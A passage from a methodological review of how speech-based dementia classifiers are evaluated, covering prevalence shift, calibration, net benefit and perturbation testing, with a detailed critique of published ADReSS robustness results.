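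Pahar and colleagues tested their classifiers on 23 people with dementia, 50 with MCI and 77 healthy people, all with diagnoses confirmed in clinics. The best average F1 was 0.87 for separating impaired from healthy people, and 0.68 when the classifier also had to tell MCI from dementia. A three-way choice is harder anyway, so the drop isn't all due to mild cases. The 0.87 may be too high, because it was the best of many combinations of question, transcription software and model. The healthy people were also younger, with an average age of 69, compared with 74 for MCI and 78 for dementia.

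Researchers still use results from clear cases to propose classifiers for early detection. Mekulu, Aqlan and Yang (2026) trained one on Cookie Theft descriptions from the Pitt corpus in *A 60-second interpretable voice model for early dementia screening*, and suggest using it in assisted living. The patients averaged 19.9 on the MMSE, compared with 29.1 for the healthy group, and Mekulu et al. acknowledge that most of the patients had established Alzheimer's disease.

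### Calibration and the choice of threshold

A classifier's probabilities are calibrated if they match how often people are ill, so that 70% of the people given a 70% probability of disease have it. A classifier trained on equal classes may be well calibrated on the benchmark, but its probabilities will be too high in a clinic where the disease is rare.

If only the prevalence has changed, a simple correction fixes this. Bayes' rule says that the odds of disease after a test are the odds beforehand multiplied by the strength of the evidence. The correction keeps the evidence and replaces the old starting odds with the new ones:

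corrected odds = original odds × [π(new) / (1 − π(new))] / [π(old) / (1 − π(old))]

Here π(old) is the prevalence in the training data and π(new) is the prevalence in the clinic. For a balanced benchmark the old starting odds are 1 to 1, and at 5% prevalence the new ones are 1 to 19, so the correction divides the odds by 19. A probability of 80% is odds of 4 to 1, which become 4 to 19, or a probability of 17%. A probability of 95% becomes 50%, and a probability of 50% becomes 5%.

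The usual threshold of 50% would therefore flag everyone in this clinic whose actual risk is above 5%. To refer only people with a risk of at least 10%, the clinic would have to raise the threshold to 68%, and for a risk of at least 30%, to 89%.

The correction assumes that patients in the benchmark produce the same distribution of inputs as patients in the real population, and that the same is true of people without the disease. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) defines prevalence shift as a change in the proportions of the classes but not in the distribution of inputs within each class. The spectrum effect violates this assumption, so no formula based on prevalence alone can correct for patients with milder disease or for people who are depressed but do not have the disease.

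The correction also needs the old prevalence. For a trained classifier, this is the share of patients with the condition in its training data, but a model may have no known training mix for the task. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* instead estimates the prevalence consistent with the model's own probabilities. In a simulation, the estimate got worse as calibration got worse, but correcting with it was still much better than not correcting at all.

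A classifier's probabilities may be too extreme or too cautious even on the benchmark, and changing the starting odds won't fix that. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) found that calibration errors in image classifiers generally grew with the gap in prevalence between development and use. Thresholds tuned on the development data did not transfer to the new setting. The only method that was consistently well calibrated rescaled and shifted the raw scores and weighted the classes by their prevalence in the new setting. It still worked when the assumed prevalence was somewhat wrong, which is useful because clinics rarely know theirs exactly.

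Mekulu and colleagues weighted the classes equally when training their classifier, then set the threshold at 0.37, where it found 90% of patients and cleared 65% of healthy people. If its probabilities are calibrated for equal classes, a score of 0.37 corresponds to a risk of only 3% at 5% prevalence. They chose the threshold to reach 90% sensitivity on the test set, so that figure was guaranteed there and may not hold for new patients. If both rates held at 5% prevalence, the classifier would flag 45 of the 50 patients and about 333 of the 950 healthy people in every 1,000 tested. Mekulu and colleagues argue that follow-up assessments can resolve false alarms, but whether 333 are acceptable depends on how harmful a false alarm is compared with a missed patient.

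### Net benefit

Net benefit combines the two kinds of error according to how much each one matters. The user first chooses t, the lowest risk of disease at which they would refer someone for further examination. At a risk of exactly t, referring and not referring are equally good. The expected gain from finding a patient, t × benefit, then equals the expected loss from a needless referral, (1 − t) × harm. The harm of a needless referral is therefore t/(1 − t) times the benefit of finding a patient, and with n people tested,

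net benefit = TP/n − FP/n × t/(1 − t)

TP (true positives) is the number of patients flagged, and FP (false positives) is the number of healthy people flagged. At t = 10%, finding one patient is worth nine needless referrals. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* (2017) gives the example of a 5% threshold, which implies that leaving a disease untreated is 19 times as bad as treating someone unnecessarily.

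A classifier is worth using only if it does better than both referring everyone and referring no one. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers* (2026), which assesses screening for opioid misuse, makes this comparison over thresholds from 5% to 50%. The next table shows the BERT model's net benefit at 5% prevalence, multiplied by 1,000 to give the equivalent number of patients found per 1,000 people with no false alarms.

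| Lowest risk worth referring (t) | BERT model | Refer everyone | Refer no one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 38 | 40 | 0 |
| 5% | 33 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 26 | −56 | 0 |
| 30% | −11 | −357 | 0 |

At t = 10%, the calculation is 0.0396 − 0.1188 × 1/9 = 0.026, so the model clearly beats both alternatives. At t = 30%, a needless referral counts for more, and the model does worse than referring no one.

The predictive values in the first table give the limits of this useful range. The model beats referring no one when t is below its positive predictive value of 25%, and it beats referring everyone when t is above 1.2%, the risk that remains after an all-clear. If specificity were at the bottom of its interval, the upper limit would drop from 25% to 12%, so the conclusion at t = 10% would still hold, but only narrowly.

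The poor result at 30% applies to the model's published yes-or-no answers. Someone who wanted to refer only high-risk people should raise the classifier's threshold, which would flag fewer healthy people and might make the net benefit positive again. Checking this requires each person's model score, which a confusion table doesn't contain.

### What balanced benchmarks are good for

Balanced benchmarks remain an efficient way to estimate both error rates when ill people are rare. At 5% prevalence, researchers would have to test about 480 unselected people to find as many patients as the 24 in the ADReSS test set. Estimating sensitivity to within 5 percentage points takes 254 patients, which would mean testing about 5,080 unselected people, ten times as many as in a balanced test set with the same number of patients. If each recording needs an expert diagnosis and a manual transcript, researchers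 may never run the larger study.

Most of the uncertainty in the BERT model's positive predictive value comes from its false alarms, so adding healthy people to the test set would reduce that uncertainty more than adding patients would. For a fixed total and these error rates, about five healthy people per patient, rather than equal numbers, would give the most precise estimate.

A sample with too many patients can also give correct predictive values if the researchers know how they drew it. Rentroia-Pacheco, Bellomo and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models*, using a breast cancer risk model and a population study in Rotterdam. In the full study, 1.69 times as many cancers occurred as the model had predicted. When they drew smaller samples containing the women with cancer and only some of the others, the ratio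 rose to 18.38. After they weighted each woman by the inverse of her chance of selection, so that someone with a one-in-ten chance counted as ten people, the ratio fell to 1.68.

This design is called a nested case–control study because both groups come from one defined population. A memory clinic could record everyone referred to it, then transcribe the recordings of all patients with dementia and a random sample of the rest. The sample would include people with depression and MCI in known proportions. ADReSS users can insert an assumed prevalence into Bayes' rule, but weighting cannot add the kinds of patients missing from the dataset.

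## Designing a perturbation test

Even if a clinic had the same mix of patients as the benchmark, its transcripts might differ. Speech recognition software mishears words, typists punctuate in their own ways, and a British patient may say "biscuit" where an American says "cookie". A perturbation test deliberately makes changes like these to existing test cases and compares the classifier's answers before and after. It can also reveal what the classifier relies on, because removing the evidence of illness should change the answer.

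A sound test takes six steps:

1. Write down in advance which changes should leave the answer alone, which should move it, and in what direction.
2. Generate the altered versions, keeping each kind of change separate.
3. Check a sample of them to make sure that the changes did what they were supposed to do.
4. Choose the measures, since accuracy alone can hide most of the effect.
5. Test enough cases to detect a drop that would matter.
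6. Report the result for every kind of change, including the worst one, along with the average.

### CheckList and contrast sets

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a test design that researchers still use. Two of its test types are based on metamorphic testing, an idea from software engineering. A programmer who doesn't know the correct output for an input may still know how the outputs for two related inputs should compare. In an invariance test, the correct output stays the same after the input is changed, and in a directional test it should move in a direction stated beforehand. CheckList also includes minimum functionality tests, which are simple made-up cases with known answers.

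"Beyond Accuracy: Behavioral Testing of NLP Models with CheckList" uses as its main example software that judges whether tweets about airlines are positive or negative. Replacing one city with another shouldn't change the result, but Google's commercial service failed this invariance test on 20.8% of the tweets. Adding a phrase such as "You are lame" shouldn't make a tweet more positive, yet the service's sentiment score rose by more than 0.1 in 34.6% of cases.

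Neither kind of test needs labelled cases, so a clinic could run both on recordings of people who have no diagnosis yet. But the tests can't replace measuring accuracy, because a program that always answered "healthy" would pass every invariance test.

Later work applied the design to other classifiers. *DECK* (2022) builds tests for depression classifiers from the symptoms in a standard questionnaire. Adding a symptom to a text should move the prediction towards depression. *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) adapts CheckList's ways of altering text to prompted language models.

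Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, 2020) asked experts to make small edits that change the correct answer, and called the results contrast sets. In one film review, "copious" jokes became "hilarious" ones, and a few similar edits turned the review from negative to positive. A BERT model classified 93.8% of the original reviews and 84.2% of the edited ones correctly. It got both versions right in 77.8% of pairs. The researchers also tested themselves on edits written by other team members and scored about 94% on both versions, so the edited reviews weren't simply harder.

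One person can make about 1,000 edits for a contrast set in a week. Gardner and colleagues warn that contrast sets have only negative predictive power. They can show that a classifier has a fault but can't prove that it has none, because nobody can try every possible edit. The same is true of every test in this section.

### What each kind of change can show

| Kind of change | Example with a Cookie Theft transcript | What it can show | Main limit |
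|---|---|---|---|
| Natural noise | Speech recognition drops "um" and mishears "sink" | How accurate the classifier would be on text like this | Covers only the noise that the researcher tried |
| Targeted removal | Delete every mention of the stool and the sink | Whether the classifier uses that evidence | The text may still contain other evidence of the same thing |
| Counterfactual edit | Change "she's doing that thing" to "she's drying a plate" | Whether one chosen difference moves the score the right way | Slow, and needs an expert |
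| Adversarial search | A program tries combinations of synonyms until the answer flips | How small a change can defeat the classifier | Gives little idea of how often such text occurs in use |

Natural noise should resemble the noise in the inputs the classifier will receive. For speech, the main source is automatic transcription, and some transcription errors do more harm than others. Balagopalan, Shkaruta and Novikova (2020), in *Impact of ASR on Alzheimer's Disease Detection*, identify missing words as the most important kind. Adding random typing errors is a poor substitute for running the clinic's own transcription software on the recordings.

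A test that removes specific content needs a prediction for how each group's scores will change. Novikova deleted the people, places, objects and actions that speakers had mentioned, and expected this to make patients harder to tell from healthy speakers. But removing these details makes a description emptier, as patients' descriptions typically are, so a more exact prediction would be that healthy speakers' scores move towards "dementia" while patients' scores stay high. Deleting "um" and "uh" should move scores towards "healthy" if such pauses are a sign of the disease. Such shifts can raise sensitivity and lower specificity, or the reverse, with little effect on overall accuracy.

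Counterfactual edits work less well for diagnoses than for film reviews. An expert can rewrite a negative review to make it positive, because being positive is a property of the text. A clinician can edit a patient's description to sound healthier, but can't say that its correct label is now "healthy", because Alzheimer's disease is a property of the person and plenty of people with early disease sound healthy. Such edits can therefore test whether the classifier's score for Alzheimer's falls as it should, but they can't be used to count right and wrong answers.

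Adversarial search is most relevant where someone gains from fooling the classifier, as a student might with essay-grading software. Few patients have a motive to fool a diagnostic classifier. The failure rate also depends on how long the search runs, so a high rate may only mean that the researcher had a lot of computing power.

### A catalogue of 68 standard changes

Two studies that both report results for "typos" may have altered the text in quite different ways. Tran (2026), in *perturber*, tries to fix this with a free catalogue of 68 named changes in 11 families. The software makes one change at a time, but users can apply several in sequence. For changes that don't rely on a language model, the same text, settings and random seed always give the same result, so another team can reproduce the altered test set exactly.

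The catalogue is for text that people type into language models, and parts of it don't suit speech transcripts. The last column of the table adds a judgement about transcripts that isn't in the catalogue.

| Family | Example | Use on speech transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Leave the text unchanged | Yes, as a baseline |
| Word level | Typing errors, split words, synonyms, missing small words | Typing errors and split words; the others may alter symptoms |
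| Character | All capitals, look-alike letters from other alphabets | Capitals; the rest rarely occur |
| Formatting | Doubled spaces, line breaks in mid-sentence | Yes |
| Normalisation | Abbreviations written out, curly quotation marks | Yes |
| Padding | Extra blank lines or quotation marks at either end | Yes |
| Context | An urgent sentence in front | Only for prompted models |
| Paraphrasing | Rewording, or translation there and back | Only after checking the symptoms |
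| Reasoning | Premises in a different order | No |
| Schema | Reordered fields in a data format | No |
| Adversarial | Instructions that a human reader can't see | Only for security tests |

A model cannot fail a perturbation test if its preprocessing removes the change. Novikova's version of BERT first converts text to lower case and removes extra spaces, so passing a test that adds capitals or doubles spaces would not be evidence of robustness. Prompted models can give different answers to the same input, so the test also needs a control that reruns the unchanged inputs. Only flips beyond the control's flip rate count as an effect of the change.

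General-purpose changes also aren't designed around the words that determine the label in a particular task. Ming, Menke and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Biomedical Publication Type and Study Design Classification with Knowledge-Guided Perturbations*, built their own changes for a classifier that sorts medical papers by study design. A case–control study remains one whether it is about bowel cancer or bladder cancer, so they used a medical dictionary to replace diseases, drugs and body parts, and aimed to leave the words about method unchanged. They replaced 30%, 50% or 100% of these terms, and in the harshest version they also deleted, inserted or swapped words at random. Grading the changes shows where performance starts to fall. Random deletion needs checking, however, because it could remove a word like "randomized", which defines the label.

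### When the wording is itself a symptom

Altering a transcript doesn't change whether the speaker has Alzheimer's disease, so the correct diagnosis stays the same. But it can change how much evidence of the disease the text contains. A drop in accuracy is a sign of brittleness only if the altered text still contains that evidence. A drop may still be worth knowing about when the evidence is gone, because a clinic with poor transcription software needs to know how accurate the classifier is on poor transcripts, whatever the reason.

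For question answering, preserving the meaning is usually enough. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) accepted a change if the right answer stayed the same and the question still included everything needed to find it. A language model checked 100 examples of each change on each benchmark, and three experts checked 35 examples of the riskier changes. The changed questions kept all the crucial information in 99.8% of the judged cases.

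Rewording a dementia transcript can preserve its meaning and still remove the symptoms. Patients tend to use pronouns where healthy people use nouns. In the ADReSS transcripts, Phelps and colleagues counted 1.10 pronouns per noun for patients and 0.60 for healthy speakers. After a language model rewrote the descriptions as a series of scenes, the ratios fell to 0.14 and 0.12. Most of the difference between the groups disappeared, although the rewritten texts were close to the originals in meaning.

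Word forms also carry some information. *Morphological Simplification in Alzheimer's Disease* (2026) describes a small neural network that received 48 measures of word form and no text. Its average F1 on the ADReSS test set was 0.65, with an interval from 0.51 to 0.77. These measures are weak evidence of illness, but a paraphrase could easily change them.

Back-translation, in which software translates a text into another language and back again, can remove signs of illness or add false ones. When Phelps and colleagues back-translated Portuguese descriptions, the results read more fluently than the originals and lost some of the oddities in the patients' language. *Open Domain Multi-document Summarization* (2022) gives an example of a news text that was translated into Danish and came back with the phrase "14 critically endangered black rhinoceros has died". In a healthy person's transcript,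 an error like that could be mistaken for a symptom.

Synonyms cause similar problems. WordNet, the dictionary from which Novikova's software took its synonyms, lists faeces as one meaning of "stool", so a program that ignores context could replace "stool" with "faeces" in a description of the boy in the picture. Tran's catalogue chooses synonyms to fit the word's meaning in its sentence, which should help. Even good synonyms are often rarer than the original words, and because a rich vocabulary is a sign of health, they may make the speaker seem healthier.

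Novikova classed back-translation and synonym replacement as natural noise that a good classifier should ignore. But she also suggests that synonym replacement made the transcripts lexically more complex, and that lexical complexity is one of the main clues to cognitive impairment. If so, replacing the words changed the evidence, and a changed prediction may have been reasonable.

Researchers can preserve the evidence most easily by changing only details that the speaker didn't produce. Spelling, capitals and most of the punctuation in a transcript come from the typist, so altering them leaves every spoken word in place. If the test changes the words themselves, researchers can measure known symptoms, such as pronouns per noun, in each group before and after the change. Clinicians who don't know the diagnoses can also rate both versions. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models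 to Input Perturbations* (2021) similarly distinguishes between types of changes to ordinary text. It applied character-level changes automatically, but people monitored and filtered the examples with deleted words, added negations or synonyms.

An automatic check on meaning is a useful first filter, but it doesn't test for symptoms. Tran asked a language model whether 313 pairs of texts meant the same. Tran separately measured how many characters had changed, to guard against the model approving every pair because the texts were nearly identical. Formatting changes preserved the meaning every time, while word-level changes did so 74% of the time. These rates come from only six source texts, none of them a patient's speech.

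Another check is to train a new classifier on altered transcripts. If it does well on altered test cases, the transcripts still contain the evidence, and the original classifier's drop was due to brittleness. Phelps and colleagues trained BERT this way on long machine-written summaries of the ADReSS descriptions. Its average F1 was 0.70, compared with 0.80 on the originals. That ten-point difference is about five people out of 48, though they describe differences of this size as small. The summaries had probably lost some of the evidence, so they would not make a fair invariance test.

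### Accuracy drop, flip rate and worst-case accuracy

The most common measure is the accuracy drop, the accuracy on the original cases minus the accuracy on the altered ones. It can miss a lot, because a change that breaks some correct answers may repair some wrong ones. The flip rate counts both:

flip rate = number of cases whose predicted category changes / n

Suppose a researcher tests ten transcripts in their original form and with three kinds of change.

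| Transcript | Original | Typing errors | Paraphrase | Transcription errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | right | wrong | right | right |
| 3 | right | right | wrong | wrong |
| 4 | right | right | right | wrong |
| 5, 6 and 7 | right | right | right | right |
| 8 | wrong | right | right | wrong |
| 9 | wrong | right | wrong | right |
| 10 | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| **Accuracy** | 70% | 70% | 70% | 60% |
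| **Flip rate** | | 40% | 20% | 30% |

Typing errors leave the accuracy at 70%, but four of the ten people get a different answer. The same thing happened in practice when Tran swapped easily confused words, such as "their" and "there", in a set of science questions. About fifty answers changed on each model, although accuracy hardly moved.

Average accuracy over the three changes is 67%, and accuracy under the worst change, transcription errors, is 60%. Romanou and colleagues also report the worst case, as the drop from the original to the worst change in a group, and the range between the best and worst changes.

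A stricter measure looks for the worst version of each case separately. Let c(i, k) be 1 if the classifier is right on version k of case i, and 0 if it is wrong. Then

worst-case accuracy = (1/n) × Σᵢ minₖ c(i, k)

Worst-case accuracy is the share of cases that the classifier gets right in every version. In the example, only transcripts 5, 6 and 7 qualify, so worst-case accuracy is 30%. Adding versions can lower this figure but cannot raise it, so it means little without the number of versions.

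*Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues, 2026) uses a related measure, the share of cases that get the same answer in every version, right or wrong. In the example it is 40%, counting transcript 10, which is wrong in every version. The paper compares this share with the share expected if the classifier's errors on different versions were independent. For a two-class problem with accuracy p and K versions, the expected share is p^K + (1 − p)^K. With 83% accuracy, that is about 40% for five versions and 1% for 24. Real classifiers should easily exceed this baseline, because a transcript that is hard in one version tends to be hard in the others, so exceeding it is only weak evidence of robustness.

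Romanou and colleagues also calculate how much of the variation in correctness comes from the changes. They average pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) over the cases, where pᵢ is the share of right answers for case i, and divide by p(1 − p), where p is the overall accuracy across all versions. The result is zero if, for each case, the model gets every version right or every version wrong. In the example, counting the original as one of four versions, the result is 0.131/0.219, or 60%. Random variation in the model's answers also counts towards this figure, so the figure is an upper limit on the effect of the changes.

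In medicine, these measures are more informative when reported with the average shift in the classifier's probability and separate counts of flips in each direction. The average shift adds information because a tiny shift can change the label of a person just below the threshold, while a large shift elsewhere may change no labels. The direction matters because, where few people are ill, a change that turns "healthy" into "dementia" for one person in ten would cause many false alarms.

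### The exact McNemar test

The McNemar test, which compares each person's two results, is the standard way to check whether chance could explain a fall in accuracy from 40 correct to 36. Let b be the number of cases that go from right to wrong, c the number that go from wrong to right, and n the total number of cases. The accuracy drop is (b − c)/n. With two classes, the flip rate is (b + c)/n.

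If the change has no overall effect on accuracy, each of the b + c changed cases is equally likely to be a loss or a gain, like the toss of a fair coin. Write m for b + c. When b is larger than c, the probability of a result at least as lopsided as the observed one, in either direction, is

p = 2 × [number of ways to choose b or more cases out of m] / 2^m

With b losses and no gains, the formula reduces to p = 2 × (1/2)^b. Four losses give 0.125, five give 0.063 and six give 0.031. At least six of the 48 people must therefore change from right to wrong before p falls below the usual limit of 0.05, a drop in accuracy of 12.5 percentage points. Each gain increases the number of losses needed.

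| Cases that improve | Cases that must get worse for p < 0.05 | Accuracy drop on 48 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 12.5 points |
| 1 | 8 | 14.6 points |
| 2 | 10 | 16.7 points |
| 3 | 12 | 18.8 points |

For sensitivity alone, the six losses must come from only 24 patients, a drop of 25 points.

Pairing still helps a great deal. Without it, a researcher comparing two Wilson intervals would get 70% to 91% for 40 correct answers and 57% to 82% for 34. These intervals overlap so much that the drop looks like noise, but a paired test gives p = 0.031 if no case went from wrong to right.

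The McNemar test checks only for a net change in accuracy. If six predictions change from right to wrong and six others from wrong to right, p is 1, even though a quarter of all predictions have flipped.

### How many cases a perturbation test needs

A test's power is the probability that it detects an effect of a given size. Suppose that a change turns 10% of all cases from right to wrong and 2% from wrong to right, for a net drop of eight points. Score each case −1, 0 or 1 according to whether it gets worse, stays the same or improves. The variance of these scores is 0.12 − 0.08² = 0.1136, or 0.12 if the change has no net effect. For 80% power, the number of cases is approximately

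n = [1.96 × √0.12 + 0.84 × √0.1136]² / 0.08² = 145

The 1.96 sets the 5% limit for false alarms and the 0.84 sets the 80% power. The exact test rejects the null hypothesis slightly less often than this approximation, so its power with 145 cases is a little below 80%.

On the 48 ADReSS test cases, the exact test would detect this drop only about 18% of the time. It would reach 80% power only for much larger effects, such as a change that turns 16% of all predictions from right to wrong and corrects none. Novikova's report that a drop of four to eight points was not significant is weak evidence that the classifier is robust, because a harmful change of that size would usually give a non-significant result.

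An interval for the flip rate is more informative than a verdict of "not significant". If four of 48 predictions flip, the flip rate is 8%, with a Wilson interval from 3% to 20%. Even if none flip, the interval extends to 7%. Someone who wants to claim robustness should state the largest acceptable flip rate in advance and show that the whole interval lies below it. If that rate is 5%, the test needs 73 people when no predictions flip, and more when any do.

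Five paraphrases of each transcript give a steadier estimate for each person, but the sample size is still 48, not 240, just as it would be with repeated recordings. Cross-validating on all 156 people would provide just about enough cases to detect the eight-point drop. Unlabelled recordings can also help, because measuring the flip rate doesn't require knowing who is ill.

### Testing many changes at once

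Each additional kind of change tested adds a chance of a false positive. Novikova's table covers 25 altered versions of the same 48 transcripts. If none of the changes had any effect, 25 independent tests with a 5% error rate would produce at least one "significant" result 72% of the time. The actual risk is lower, because the versions overlap and the exact test's false-positive rate is below 5% with so few cases.

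The Bonferroni correction, the simplest, divides the significance threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests. With 25 tests, the threshold becomes 0.002, and the classifier must go from right to wrong on at least ten of the 48 people, a drop of 21 points, for the result to count as significant. This reduces false alarms but makes real harm even harder to detect. A researcher with a small test set is better off naming one or two changes in advance as the main test, ideally those most likely to occur in use, and presenting the rest as exploratory.

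The worst condition looks worse than it is, for the same reason that the best score in a competition is inflated. Suppose that each of 25 changes turns 6% of predictions from right to wrong and another 6% from wrong to right, so that none affects accuracy overall. On 48 cases, the measured drops would have a standard deviation of √(0.12/48), or five percentage points. If the changes flip cases independently, the worst of the 25 will show a drop of about ten points on average. On 1,000 cases, it would show a drop of about two. With enough data, a researcher can correct for this by finding the worst change on half the cases and measuring its effect on the other half.

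## Perturbation results for classifiers fine-tuned on dementia transcripts

The most detailed perturbation test of a dementia classifier was published in 2021, on a model that is small by current standards. Novikova concluded that her fine-tuned BERT model was robust to natural variation in wording but did not respond enough when clinically important content was missing. Forty-eight transcripts are too few to establish that robustness, and the results in her own table contradict much of the claim about missing content.

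### Twenty-five altered versions of 48 transcripts

Novikova trained BERT on the original ADReSS training transcripts and altered only the test transcripts, so any change in the results comes from the altered text.

Some of her changes were meant to imitate natural noise, which a good classifier should ignore. She back-translated the transcripts through German, and she replaced between 10% and 90% of the words with either WordNet synonyms or their nearest neighbours in word2vec. Word2vec places words close together if people use them in similar contexts, so a neighbour may not be a synonym. For example, "boy" could become "girl".

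Other changes removed signs of the disease, and she expected these to make the task harder. One deleted every "um" and "uh". The others deleted the speaker's mentions of people, places, objects or actions, or of all four. The last column of the table is reconstructed from her published rates.

| Change to the test transcripts | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity | People called ill (of 48) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
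| None | 83% | 79% | 88% | 22 |
| "Um" and "uh" deleted | 83% | 79% | 88% | 22 |
| People deleted | 79% | 79% | 79% | 24 |
| Places deleted | 77% | 83% | 71% | 27 |
| Objects deleted | 75% | 92% | 58% | 32 |
| Actions deleted | 77% | 92% | 63% | 31 |
| All four deleted | 81% | 96% | 67% | 31 |
| Back-translation | 75% | 75% | 75% | 24 |

The word replacements gave these results, with accuracy first, then sensitivity and specificity:

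| Words replaced | Word2vec neighbours | WordNet synonyms |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 83 / 88 / 79 | 77 / 88 / 67 |
| 20% | 81 / 88 / 75 | 75 / 75 / 75 |
| 30% | 81 / 83 / 79 | 77 / 79 / 75 |
| 40% | 81 / 88 / 75 | 75 / 83 / 67 |
| 50% | 81 / 75 / 88 | 75 / 75 / 75 |
| 60% | 83 / 88 / 79 | 71 / 67 / 75 |
| 70% | 71 / 67 / 75 | 81 / 83 / 79 |
| 80% | 75 / 75 / 75 | 81 / 88 / 75 |
| 90% | 77 / 79 / 75 | 77 / 83 / 71 |

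Novikova calls the model robust to replacing up to 40% of the words because the drops in accuracy were not significant in a McNemar test. The drops after deleting content were not significant either, but from these she concludes that the model isn't sensitive enough. She interprets the same kind of result favourably in one case and unfavourably in the other, although with 48 people a non-significant drop is weak evidence for either conclusion.

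Back-translation reduced the number of correct answers by four, a change too small for the McNemar test to detect on a test set of this size. Even if only four answers changed, the data would be consistent with a true drop of anywhere from almost zero to about 16 percentage points.

The replacement results also go up and down in a way that looks like noise. With synonyms, the model did better when 70% or 80% of the words were replaced than when 10% were. The table gives no reason to treat 40% as a limit. Repeating the random replacement several times at each level would have shown how much the results depend on which words the software picked.

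### Deleting content moved the answers towards dementia

Deleting all four kinds of content reduced accuracy less than deleting only the objects. This result makes sense only when the results for patients and healthy speakers are considered separately.

With the objects removed, the model classified 32 people as having dementia instead of 22. It correctly identified three more patients but also misclassified seven more healthy people, so the number of correct classifications fell by only four. The model's response to the missing content fits the prediction that emptier descriptions would move healthy speakers towards "dementia" and leave most patients' classifications unchanged.

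This reading comes from the published rates and is not Novikova's. She notes that sensitivity and specificity moved in opposite directions when words were replaced, but doesn't discuss the larger shift when content was deleted.

A McNemar test can also assess the direction of the changes, by comparing how many people the classifier switched to "dementia" with how many it switched to "healthy". Novikova doesn't publish the individual changes, but deleting objects caused a net ten switches to "dementia". If there were no switches the other way, p is 0.002, and it stays below 0.05 with up to five. With a Bonferroni correction for the five deletions, the result is significant only if there was at most one. The evidence is good for a test set of this size, but someone should repeat the test with the hypothesis written down first.

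Damaged text in general could explain part of the shift. The model classified more than 22 people as ill in 21 of the 25 altered versions, and fewer than 22 in only one. Replacing words added about three people to that count on average. Odd word choices that resemble a patient's are a more likely explanation than the greater lexical complexity Novikova proposes, because a richer vocabulary should have made the model flag fewer people.

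Deleting objects or actions added nine or ten people to those called ill, well above this background level. Novikova also measured how far each change moved the transcripts within BERT's numerical representation, using the Wasserstein distance, the least total movement needed to turn one cloud of points into another. Back-translation moved them further than deleting objects did (6.02 against 2.45), yet it added only two people. The model therefore seems to react to the loss of objects in particular, rather than to the amount of change.

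She concludes from correlations between this distance and performance that the model's weak response to deletions has causes inside the model. The paper's correlation of +0.77 between distance and accuracy for word2vec replacements appears to be wrong, since the nine rows in its table give about −0.55. Correlations based on five to nine rows would be weak evidence even if they were correct.

Length is another possible explanation, because deleting words makes a transcript shorter and patients say less on average. According to *Pitfalls and Limits in Automatic Dementia Assessment* (2025), word count and age alone can give up to 73% accuracy on ADReSS. A fair control would delete the same number of other words.

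Kang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, ran an experiment of this kind on the same 48 test transcripts. Their classifier was a support vector machine trained on embeddings from a frozen BERT model. They removed growing shares of 39 keywords related to the picture, such as "cookie", "sink" and "overflow", and measured the transcripts' average distance from the boundary between the two classes. The average crossed to the dementia side once they had removed 70% of the keywords. Similar removals of other words did not have this effect, so length alone is unlikely to explain the result. However, removing common words such as "the" also moved transcripts some way towards the boundary.

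Of the deletions, only removing "um" and "uh" changed nothing, so there is no sign that the model relied on these pauses. But Novikova reports only categories, so smaller shifts in probability may have been missed, and changes in opposite directions within a group would cancel out.

### The gender gap among healthy speakers

Novikova found no difference in error rates between men and women with Alzheimer's disease. Among healthy speakers, the model misclassified women more often than men under every type of change. The gap was largest for synonym replacement, at 14% on average, and was significant in a t-test (p < 0.005). Because ADReSS is balanced by gender, she attributes the gap to a bias that BERT acquired before fine-tuning.

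The test set contains only 13 healthy women and 11 healthy men. If the 14% gap is in percentage points, it corresponds to roughly four women and two men wrongly flagged in a typical version. Comparing four out of 13 with two out of 11 gives a p-value of about 0.65. The t-test probably gave a much smaller value because it treated altered versions of the same transcripts as separate evidence. Two women whose original descriptions were close to the threshold could account for the whole gap.

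A real gap of this size would matter, because healthy women would get more false alarms than healthy men. A study would need about 150 healthy people of each gender to detect it four times out of five.

### Rewritten transcripts

Phelps and colleagues changed the wording far more thoroughly. They had a language model, Llama 3.3, rewrite every ADReSS description as a summary of one of three lengths or as a storyboard, a list of scenes. The new texts shared hardly any word sequences with the originals, scoring 0.02 to 0.03 on BLEU, which measures this overlap from 0 to 1. Their similarity in meaning to the originals, measured with embeddings, was 0.59 to 0.67, and the researchers regard values above 0.6 as high.

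Next, they had one model draw a picture from each storyboard and another describe the picture. They then trained a BERT classifier on each kind of text and tested it on the same kind.

| Text used for training and testing | Average F1 | Patients correct | Healthy people correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original transcripts | 0.80 | 82% | 78% |
| One-sentence summaries | 0.70 | 70% | 70% |
| Concise summaries | 0.67 | 56% | 79% |
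| Long summaries | 0.70 | 60% | 82% |
| Storyboards | 0.69 | 72% | 68% |
| Descriptions of generated pictures | 0.53 | 59% | 48% |

Phelps and colleagues conclude that language models are robust to changes in surface form, but the experiment doesn't test that, because each classifier was trained on rewritten text. A model trained on original transcripts might do much worse on a summary, which is unlike any of its training data.

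The results show that what people say about the picture carries information about the disease, even without their own wording. With only one sentence per person, the classifier reached an F1 of 0.70. The wording also matters, since the classifier did significantly worse with every rewritten version than with the originals over ten training runs. With long summaries, it missed about five more patients, which accounted for the whole loss. Perhaps the language model tidied up the patients' descriptions until they sounded healthy.

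In a second dataset, Brazilians told a story from seven pictures. Classification scores were higher with the storyboards than with the original Portuguese (0.66 against 0.62), but about half of the gain came from first translating the texts into English. Only 23 of the 139 speakers had Alzheimer's disease, and the storyboard classifier found about three more of them.

*Data Augmentation for Dementia Detection in Spoken Language* (2022) comes closer to the missing experiment. It reports how a model trained only on original ADReSS transcripts performed on altered ones. Accuracy was 97% on the unaltered transcripts, 90% after a few sentences were deleted, 83% after back-translation and 79% after paraphrasing.

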